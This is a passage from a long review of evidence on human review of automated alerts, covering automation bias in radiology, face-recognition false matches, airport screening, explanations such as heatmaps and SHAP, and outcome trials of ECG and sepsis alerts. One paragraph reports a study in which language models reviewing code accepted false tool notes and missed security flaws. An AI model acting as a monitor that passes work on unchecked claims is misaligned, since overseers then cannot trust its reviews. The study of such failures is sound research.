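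| Experiment | Measure | Compared with | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct BI-RADS rating | Correct suggestion | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Certain that a falsely marked spot is not an aneurysm | No AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct choice of next step for the patient | Reasonable risk estimate | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

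In all three experiments, experienced readers resisted wrong output better, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Kim's most experienced readers showed no change, but there were only three of them. Dratsch's most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The pathology experiment suggests a smaller difference. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance was about 0.18 lower among people with more than 15 years' experience than among those with under five, though only two of the 28 participants had under five.

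Experienced readers may resist wrong output because they are better at the task, without being more sceptical of computers. Someone who can see that a spot is a loop in a vessel doesn't need advice about it. Inexperienced readers may be right to follow an AI that is usually better than they are. Kim's inexperienced radiologists found every aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed aneurysm and of an unnecessary scan, as in the cost rule for following alerts. It also depends on the program's sensitivity. Kim and colleagues chose only scans on which the program had marked something, so their radiologists had few chances to miss an aneurysm that the program had also missed.

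People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This suggests that a second human opinion may also mislead a reviewer if she sees it before forming her own.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

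### From opinion to action

People may act on an alert without fully believing it. In the breast-imaging simulation, misleading risk estimates reduced the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct BI-RADS ratings, which residents based on the written findings, fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop could have been due to chance.

The gap between the fall in correct ratings and the fall in correct decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did not test whether one fall was larger than the other. The ratings also had less room to fall, because early-stage residents rated only 57.3% of cases correctly even with a reasonable estimate. With misleading estimates, their correct ratings fell by about a third and their correct decisions by about two fifths, which is not a large difference in a group of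 ten people. The effect on decisions could still be dangerous. When the AI gave a low risk for a case of cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step in only 48% of readings, compared with 92% when the estimate was reasonable.

The aneurysm experiment shows more directly how a small change of opinion can lead to action. Inexperienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings when they saw the AI's marks, compared with nine without them. Two of the nine radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An evaluator who asks reviewers only whether they agree with an alert could therefore underestimate its effect on what they do.

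### Time pressure

To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 readings in each condition. But they moved further towards the AI's figure with the countdown, with their average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on the scale from 0 to 1.

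The researchers also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. In the readings where participants gave up a correct answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each group had only 19 such readings, and the errors varied by almost as much as their average, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The rise in reliance is better supported, but it is small. A countdown also only roughly imitates a long queue of patients. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results, including a study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Their AI also showed reasons for its estimates, so the effect might differ for unexplained alerts.

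### False matches in face recognition

A reviewer can miss a false alert even if the classifier has no influence on her, because the case may look risky to her too. Face recognition is a good test of this. The software scores how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The match is false if the photographs show different people. Police forces and border agencies often ask a person to check the matches.

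Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well untrained people catch false matches by four commercial algorithms of comparable accuracy. Using photographs of about 2,100 people, they found the thresholds at which each algorithm would wrongly match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million pairs of different people. These thresholds divide the false matches into three bands, ranging from pairs that would pass only a lenient threshold to pairs that would also pass a strict one. To test people on difficult examples, the researchers chose three pairs from each band with the highest or nearly the highest scores.

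Each of 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm. Nine were false matches, three from each band, and three were true matches. The volunteers had no time limit and answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the match.

Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. The study's values for d′ and for the volunteers' tendency to answer "different" also give approximate rates for each algorithm:

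| False matches wrongly accepted | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Algorithm B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| Algorithm C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| Algorithm D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting. Their figures show a much smaller drop, from 91.5% of false matches caught to 79%. The share that volunteers missed more than doubled.

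The pattern fits the theory of shared errors. Pairs that a strict algorithm wrongly matches also tend to look alike to people, so when the threshold rises, reviewers remove a smaller share of the remaining false matches. A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer false matches in total, but review adds less to the reliability of each confirmed match. Suppose an agency compares a million pairs of photographs of different people, and its reviewers accept false matches at the rates in the last row. At the one-in-1,000 threshold, the algorithm produces 1,000 false matches and reviewers accept about 88. At the one-in-100,000 threshold, it produces ten and they accept two or three.

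The differences between algorithms could matter to an agency choosing which one to buy. In the highest band, people accepted 29% of algorithm C's false matches but only about 16% of those from A and D, although the three would score similarly if tested without human reviewers. However, each rate depends on just three pairs of faces, so a different choice of pairs could change the ranking. For example, algorithm C's rate would be 29% if two of its pairs each fooled 15% of volunteers and the third fooled 57%. With 200 volunteers per algorithm, the rates are precise for those pairs but not for the algorithm's false matches in general.

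Volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. The researchers had chosen true matches with low scores, so people would probably recognise more of them in practice. Volunteers may also have come to expect pairs not to match, since three quarters of them showed different people.

Nobody told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, so the experiment measures only how hard the false matches are to spot. A police officer who knows that the software has declared a match might accept more false matches. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers, but they also expect people to spot a smaller share of false matches at thresholds stricter than they could test. Their photographs were high quality, unlike many security camera images.

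### When the alert is missing

A classifier can also mislead people by failing to flag a risk. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers detected a median of 71% of these without the AI but only 39% with it, despite having a median of 14 years' experience.

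False prompts had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm experiment. For 14 mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the researchers saw this as a sign that readers reviewed false prompts more quickly and superficially. The eye-tracking evidence for that is slight, since the average fixation on these images fell only from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

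Both results may have a simpler explanation, which is that readers were less inclined to call any mammogram suspicious the second time. They would then miss more cancers and also raise fewer false alarms. All of them read without AI first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI did flag would help test this explanation, since a general shift should have lowered sensitivity for those too. Even without AI, readers wrongly judged most of these 14 mammograms to be suspicious, so they and the AI were already making many of the same mistakes.

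Airport screeners face a related problem when a machine looks for only one of the threats they must find. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 professional screeners who inspected 534 X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around 48 of the 64 bombs and also raised 32 false alarms. For one group of screeners, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags that contained a gun or knife, but the frame marked a different part of the bag. A third group saw equal numbers of both. Screeners missed more knives when the frame marked the wrong part of the bag.

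In the second group, every bag with an alarm contained something prohibited, so a screener who rejected all of them would have missed no gun or knife in those bags. The screeners had practised on 66 images with feedback, but the researchers had not told them how the false alarms were distributed. They seem to have taken each frame as a prompt to check that spot for explosives, and some overlooked the knife elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues suggest sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection, or giving screeners clear instructions about what to do when the item in the frame is harmless.

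A false alarm and a miss may be especially harmful in combination. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites a fault-detection experiment in which an AI sometimes missed a fault and marked a fault-free area of the same image. This reduced people's performance by more than the separate effects of the two errors combined. Müller also notes that in the airport experiment, the detector's mistakes reduced the screeners' performance but not their trust in it, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem.

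### Rare targets and frequent errors

Participants in these experiments see what they are looking for more often than most reviewers do at work. Two thirds of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer, whereas routine screening in a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews found about five cancers per 1,000 women. In the airport experiment, 24% of the bags contained a prohibited article. This difference matters because people become less willing to report a threat when they rarely see one. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, many airports counter this by inserting images of fictional threats into the X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and learn whether they caught them.

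The absence of an alert was also much less reliable in the mammography experiment than it is in a clinic. Of the 20 mammograms the AI judged clear, 14 (70%) showed cancer. For real screening, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports pooled proportions of missed cancers between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the threshold. Readers in a clinic have much more reason to relax when the AI raises no alert. The fall from 71% to 39% might therefore be larger in practice, but it would apply to far fewer cases.

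Critics of these experiments, including Sánchez on Dratsch's study, object that the simulated AI is wrong far more often than a real one would be. That objection is fair when the AI suggests a rating for every image, but a classifier's alerts can be wrong even more often than the simulated AI's suggestions. In the example of 100,000 cases, 86% of the alerts are false, compared with 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main test. A reviewer who sees mostly false alerts will probably learn to distrust them. The experiments were too short to show this, and some discouraged such distrust. Kim and colleagues, for instance, first showed their radiologists five scans on which the AI was right.

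*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), an earlier airport study by the same lead researcher, supports this concern. In the study, 122 screeners worked with explosives detectors of varying quality, and how readily they followed an alarm depended on its PPV. When the PPV is below 50%, Hügli and colleagues recommend telling screeners exactly how to respond to an alarm. By that standard, staff who receive sepsis alerts with a PPV of 12% should also have such instructions. The high rates at which radiologists accepted wrong suggestions are a poor guide to what those staff will do, because the staff are more likely to make the mistake of dismissing a true alert along with the false ones.

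Small numbers of readers limit much of the medical evidence. The pathology experiment, the aneurysm experiment, the two mammogram experiments and the breast-imaging simulation each had between nine and 28 participants. Even hundreds of readings by the same few people cannot show how much reviewers differ from one another. The aneurysm experiment measured the effect of experience by comparing groups of three people, and the breast-imaging simulation did so with groups of ten.

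None of the readings affected a real patient or passenger. People might check an alert more carefully if a mistake could harm someone. They might also follow it more often, since a doctor who wrongly overrules an alert may have to defend that decision in court, as two of Kim's radiologists feared.

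## Experiments that compare alerts with and without explanations

Researchers have tested in dozens of experiments whether explaining a classifier's alerts helps reviewers deal with the wrong ones. Explanations have helped much less often than their supporters hoped. The experiments bear on an older dispute about whether an organisation should put its effort into explaining a classifier or into testing it.

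### The case for validation and the case for reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that when people know little about causes, as is common in medicine, showing that a method works can matter more than explaining how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar view of medical AI in 2021, calling for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct route to the goals that people hope explanations will serve (quoted in Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*). Some trials found benefits even though clinicians received little or no reason for an alert. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some groups of healthcare staff cared more about proof of benefit to patients than about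 explanations.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added to an opaque model, but concludes instead that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly, so that nobody has to rely on a second model to explain the first. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite two studies in which using readable models made no significant difference to how well people decided. These results only partly answer Rudin's argument, because a readable model also lets outsiders find its mistakes before anyone uses it.

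Others argue that a reviewer can't contest an alert without knowing the reasons for it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) ask whether clinicians can be expected to take responsibility for the outcome if they don't fully understand how an AI reached its decision. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, and Nicolson and colleagues read this as a preference for explainable systems.

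The two sides are partly answering different questions. Validation can show that 86% of a classifier's alerts are false, but it can't identify which ones. Explanations might, but only if they describe the model correctly and the reviewer can use them to recognise a false alert.

### What an explanation shows

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affect the model's output, but it doesn't show what about those parts mattered. A radiographer who sees a coloured patch over a wrist can't tell whether the model responded to a fracture or to something harmless in the same place. The patch may not even reflect the model. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many heatmap methods produced explanations that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain.

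A feature attribution divides the score among the facts in the record. Suppose a sepsis model gives most patients a score of 0.10, but gives 0.50 to anyone who has both a fast pulse and high blood lactate. SHAP, a common attribution method, would typically split the extra 0.40 equally, assigning 0.20 to each fact. A nurse who knows that the pulse is fast only because the patient has been walking might subtract its share and settle on 0.30. But the model would have given 0.10 if the pulse were normal, so the attribution would mislead her about how the model works, even though the shares add up correctly.

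Different methods can also give different reasons for the same alert. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians an alert with two sets of three reasons, one from each of two methods. One method's top reason was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method did not list that vital sign.

An example-based explanation shows the case beside earlier ones that the model treats as similar. Nicolson and colleagues used a version that matches parts of an ultrasound image to parts of training images, with the message "this looks like that". Their display showed only four matches, which accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average. The resemblance may also mean nothing to a person. One clinician complained that the highlighted boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front.

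### More trust, more agreement and better error detection

Explanations can increase people's trust in a classifier, an attitude researchers measure with questionnaires. They can also make people agree with it more often, whether or not it is right. For a review step, though, explanations need to help reviewers reject more of the false alerts without also rejecting more of the true ones.

The example of 100,000 cases shows how much the results can differ. The first row gives the original reviewer's results, and the other two show invented effects of adding explanations.

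| | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | PPV after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 720 of 800 | 1,485 of 4,950 | 32.7% |
| Explanations increase agreement | 760 of 800 | 2,228 of 4,950 | 25.4% |
| Explanations improve error detection | 720 of 800 | 990 of 4,950 | 42.1% |

In the second row, the reviewer reaches 40 more people at risk, but she would have reached even more by confirming every alert without reading the explanations. The explanations help her tell true alerts from false ones only in the third row.

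An experiment that shows people only correct advice cannot distinguish better judgment from greater agreement, because anyone who agrees more often will also be right more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct. The paper notes that wrong advice could have different effects.

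### Wrong advice with a list of reasons

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) asked 23 participants, most of them doctors, to decide whether to admit ten invented patients who had cancer and COVID-19. For the first five patients, participants saw a risk score and a recommendation to admit or discharge, a display much like an unexplained alert. For the other five, they also saw a chart of the facts that had contributed to the score, and a plot of how earlier patients with various scores had fared.

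The tool considered only the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly recommended discharge for two patients who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) followed the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation, and 11 (48%) did when it came with one. The explanation may have helped, but the difference is only four people, and it compares two different patients whom everyone saw in the same order. The danger may have been easier to spot in the patient whose recommendation was explained.

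Explanations also seemed to help participants agree with the tool faster. When participants followed the tool, their median time per patient was 48 seconds without explanations and 38 seconds with them. Wysocki and colleagues warn that people may use an explanation to confirm what they already think. Practice may also have made participants faster, since the explained cases always came last. When participants disagreed with the tool, they took longer with explanations (84 seconds versus 61), but that difference could be due to chance. Trust did not change significantly, and as many participants found the tool more helpful for safe decisions with explanations as found it less helpful (26% each).

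### Heatmaps with a poor classifier

Rainey and colleagues tested heatmaps with an AI that did well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands from a hospital. The 94 participants (54 students and 40 qualified radiographers) received three examinations each. They judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one. Finally, they learned whether the AI had found an abnormality and how confident it was, and judged the whole examination.

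| Average accuracy | No AI | With heatmap | With the AI's decision too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| All participants, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

From the first column to the last, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The rise was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues report no significant change when the AI was wrong.

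When the AI was right, participants' average accuracy was the same with the heatmap as without it, and rose only when they learned the AI's decision. The only significant effect that Rainey and colleagues report for the heatmap alone was lower accuracy on examinations that contained an abnormality.

The gain of 13.4 points may also exaggerate the benefit of the AI's decision. Participants judged single images in the first two columns but whole examinations in the third, and a fracture is probably easier to find after seeing the bone from several angles. Seeing more angles would also have hidden part of the loss when the AI was wrong. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which may partly explain why their unaided accuracy was close to guessing.

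Average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale over the experiment, among students and radiographers alike. Yet participants still became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following it.

Better classifiers have not made heatmaps much more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

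*An Exploratory Study* cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the AI was deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. Jabbour and colleagues also showed some of the clinicians explanations, but these did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. Explanations ought to help most in such cases, because the reviewer might see from them that the model is relying on the wrong facts.

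### Ten clinicians, ten responses

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of the participants had been trained to do this by eye. Each participant judged 65 images three times, at least a day apart, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an example-based explanation.

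| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Reliance that counts as appropriate | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate clearly helped. None of the changes in the last column was significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants would have done better if they had copied its estimate every time.

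The last row uses a new definition of appropriate reliance. A clinician's reliance is appropriate if she moves from her first estimate towards the model's when the model's is more accurate, or doesn't when it is less accurate. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old and she first says 26. If the model's estimate is 29 and she moves to 27, her reliance is appropriate. If the model's estimate is 36 and she moves to 28, Nicolson and colleagues call this over-reliance, because the model was off by six weeks and she was off by only four. But her new estimate is more accurate than her first, and she had no way to know whose error was larger.

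The definition is useful for estimates that are never exactly right or wrong, but a high score does not prove that a clinician can detect errors. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so a participant who always moved their estimate towards the model's would probably score well without judging whether the model was accurate in each case.

Individual results also varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one of them by 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some of this variation would occur even if explanations had no effect.

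Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who later called the explanations helpful had mostly improved, but a hospital would learn this too late to decide who should see explanations. Participants also became slightly more confident with explanations, although their accuracy did not significantly improve. Their reported trust hardly changed and, if anything, fell.

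### When reasons make checking easier

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. They collected published results for 29 tasks, including predicting reoffending, detecting fraud and treating sepsis, and looked for complementary performance, where a person with an AI does better than either alone.

In 21 of the 29 tasks, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three more, the pair did better than either alone, but this also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the pair did better than either alone in all five. This link between verification and better performance is a little less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld could already know each study's results when they decided whether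 its explanations allowed verification.

The best test of the idea is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first of five studies, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path through the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

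The path made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected an effect in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a large maze, but a small maze is easy to solve without help. Later studies found that explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, and that people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people rely on an AI partly because checking its answers takes effort, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy enough.

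This result may not carry over to risk alerts, because every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible mistake. A false sepsis alert can come with accurate reasons, since a patient can have a fast pulse and high lactate without an infection. A bad reason also doesn't prove that an alert is false. Fok and Weld note that even if a path goes through a wall, another path may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a patient may have sepsis even if the model flagged her for an irrelevant fact.

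Many alerts also predict something nobody can check yet. A list of reasons for a high reoffending score does not show whether a defendant will reoffend. Alerts about existing text should be easier to verify, but in the study of toxic comments that Fok and Weld include, highlighting influential words did not help people and the classifier together outperform either alone. Perhaps reading the whole comment took hardly any longer than reading the highlighted words. Highlights might save a reviewer much more effort when one sentence in a long file is enough to confirm or reject the alert.

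Making people think harder is not enough either. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment that forced participants to engage with the task, for example by making them wait for the explanation. The participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

The same problem arises when the reviewer is an AI. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. False notes that the code had a necessary safeguard lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes, even though the models could check every note against the code. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. Having a model check each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, while a second model gained less, possibly by chance. People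 may respond differently, but the experiment shows that a reviewer may not check the reasons it is given, even when it can.

### What clinicians say about reasons

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024 about alerts that predict when a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations, especially for complicated patients and junior staff. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would probably always take an alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, and work out for herself what was wrong. Conflicting explanations for the same alert did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was correct.

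Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less once they know from experience how well it performs. This is plausible, and it would partly reconcile the two sides of the dispute, because experience with a tool is an informal kind of validation. But it is mostly a forecast, because nobody followed the clinicians over time to see whether they stopped reading the explanations. Eleven of the 14 had used decision-support tools that did not rely on AI, and the other three had used no computerised ones.

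The interviews also concern trust more than error detection. Both test alerts were correct, so the clinicians had no false alerts to catch. Twelve of the 14 said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. Judging a tool this way does not protect against mistakes that the clinician and the classifier share.

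## Trials and comparisons of outcomes when alerts are in use

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when their doctors receive alerts, whereas the experiments described so far show only how people respond to test cases. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors receive alerts, so the two groups of patients should otherwise differ only by chance.

Trials that measure outcomes while alerts are in use are rare. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies that compared AI tools in live use with ordinary care in general adult medicine. They found nine, six of them randomised trials. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomised.

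### What a trial of an alert measures

A trial measures the joint effect of the classifier, the message that delivers its alerts and what staff do in response. Suppose the 100,000 cases in the example are hospital patients. The classifier raises 800 true alerts, but staff have already noticed 600 of these patients. They act on 100 of the other 200 alerts, and treatment saves one in ten of those 100 patients, so the alerts save ten lives. The alerts would save nobody if staff ignored them, had already noticed all 800 patients or had no effective treatment, even though the classifier would be just as accurate.

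A trial could also easily miss a benefit of this size. If 300 patients in 100,000 would die without alerts and 290 with them, even a trial with 100,000 patients in each group could not distinguish the difference from chance.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cite a large randomised trial in which a system did not improve patients' outcomes despite an AUC above 0.85. They also cite a trial of a display that showed how each patient's risk was changing but did not require any particular response, which did not improve outcomes either. They suggest that the model's modest accuracy (0.63 to 0.73), the COVID-19 pandemic or the way the hospitals introduced the display may explain the second result. The trial did not separate these factors, so it cannot show which one mattered.

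Good results are ambiguous in the same way. Taj and colleagues describe a 2022 trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. For one group, the doctors saw a warning flag and a pharmacist received an automatic message. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacists may account for most of the improvement, but no group had the flag alone, so the trial cannot separate their effect from the flag's.

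### An electrocardiogram alert and deaths within 90 days

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) provides some of the best evidence that an alert with little or no explanation can save lives. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. A deep learning model used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. Only the doctors of patients in the alert group received the results.

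The American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) reports that doctors received a text message within minutes if the model rated a patient as high-risk, and could see low-risk results without being alerted. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah, the warning went to the attending physician's smartphone. The trial's abstract mentions warning messages and an AI report but no reasons for the rating, so the alerts seem to have come with little or no explanation.

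Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients still alive were dying, was 0.83, meaning the death rate was 17% lower with alerts. The 95% interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the benefit could have been close to zero.

The results for high-risk patients make chance a less likely explanation. Their hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), in an analysis planned in advance. Topol, in *when medical ai is lifesaving*, reports that seven fewer of every 100 high-risk patients died and that almost all of the trial's benefit was in this group. A test of whether the effect differed between high-risk and low-risk patients gave a P value of 0.026. This pattern is expected if the alerts caused the benefit, because only high-risk patients set them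 off.

It is less clear how the alerts prevented deaths. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group, and fewer of them died of heart problems (0.2% compared with 2.4%). But that 2.2-point difference is less than a third of the seven-point fall in all deaths. Most of the patients whom the alerts saved would therefore have died of something else, even though the model used only heart data. The alerts may have worked simply by prompting doctors to examine patients again, in which case the doctors may not have needed to know what the model had detected. The researchers write that the means by which the alert reduced deaths "are to be fully elucidated".

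The trial may have underestimated the benefit. It randomised patients, not doctors, so the same doctors could have patients in both groups. If the alerts made them more watchful in general, control patients would have benefited too. Taj and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as low, but a trial with 39 physicians in Taiwan is limited evidence of how the same message would work elsewhere.

### Two alerts for weak hearts

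Two other trials tested ECG models that screen for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Both trials counted new diagnoses instead of deaths.

The first, EAGLE (2021), randomised 120 primary care teams in the United States. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received an email when a patient's result was positive. The email suggested considering an echocardiogram and reminded them that a report was in the patient's record. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining it received further emails. EAGLE therefore tested a classifier together with a recommended action and reminders.

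*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar model on hospital patients in Taiwan whose doctors were not heart specialists. The doctors saw an on-screen alert and decided for themselves what to do.

| Alert group compared with control group | EAGLE, primary care | Tsai and colleagues, hospital |
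|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 22,641 | 13,631 |
| New diagnoses among all patients | 2.1% v 1.6% | 1.5% v 1.1% |
| New diagnoses among high-risk patients | 19.5% v 14.5% | 13.0% v 8.9% |
| High-risk patients who had an echocardiogram | 49.6% v 38.1% | 36.7% v 42.5% |

In both trials, doctors made four or five more diagnoses for every 100 high-risk patients when they received alerts. In EAGLE, the obvious explanation is that more of these patients had a scan. In the hospital trial, about the same proportion of all patients had a scan with alerts (17.1%) as without (17.3%), and high-risk patients were slightly less likely to have one if their doctors received alerts.

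With alerts, the hospital doctors seem to have been better at choosing whom to scan. Of the high-risk patients who had a scan, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction in the alert group, compared with 20.2% in the control group. The alert alone can't explain this, because the model had rated every patient in the comparison as high-risk. Tsai and colleagues suggest that consultations with heart specialists explain the difference. Doctors consulted these specialists for 29.3% of high-risk patients in the alert group and 23.5% in the control group. Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after seeing the main results, so this explanation needs a separate test.

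Tsai and colleagues originally registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several hospitals, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the main outcome. The trial instead ran at one hospital and counted any ejection fraction of 50% or less within 30 days. They updated the registry in October 2024, well after the last patients entered the trial. They argue that the higher cut-off suits hospital patients better because it includes mildly weak hearts, but the choice may have affected the result. Each group had 18 new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 30% or less, so the alerts did not increase diagnoses among patients with the weakest hearts. Taj and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

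Death rates within 30 days were similar with alerts (4.3%) and without them (4.5%). The hazard ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.17. Treatment for a weak heart may take much longer than a month to save lives, so this result does not show that the extra diagnoses were useless.

Unlike counting deaths, counting diagnoses also favours any alert that makes people look harder. In child protection, for example, more visits would probably uncover more abuse even if the same number of children were being harmed. Depending on what the organisation counts, the alerts could look like a success or a failure even if they made no difference to any child.

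### Alerts that a whole team can see

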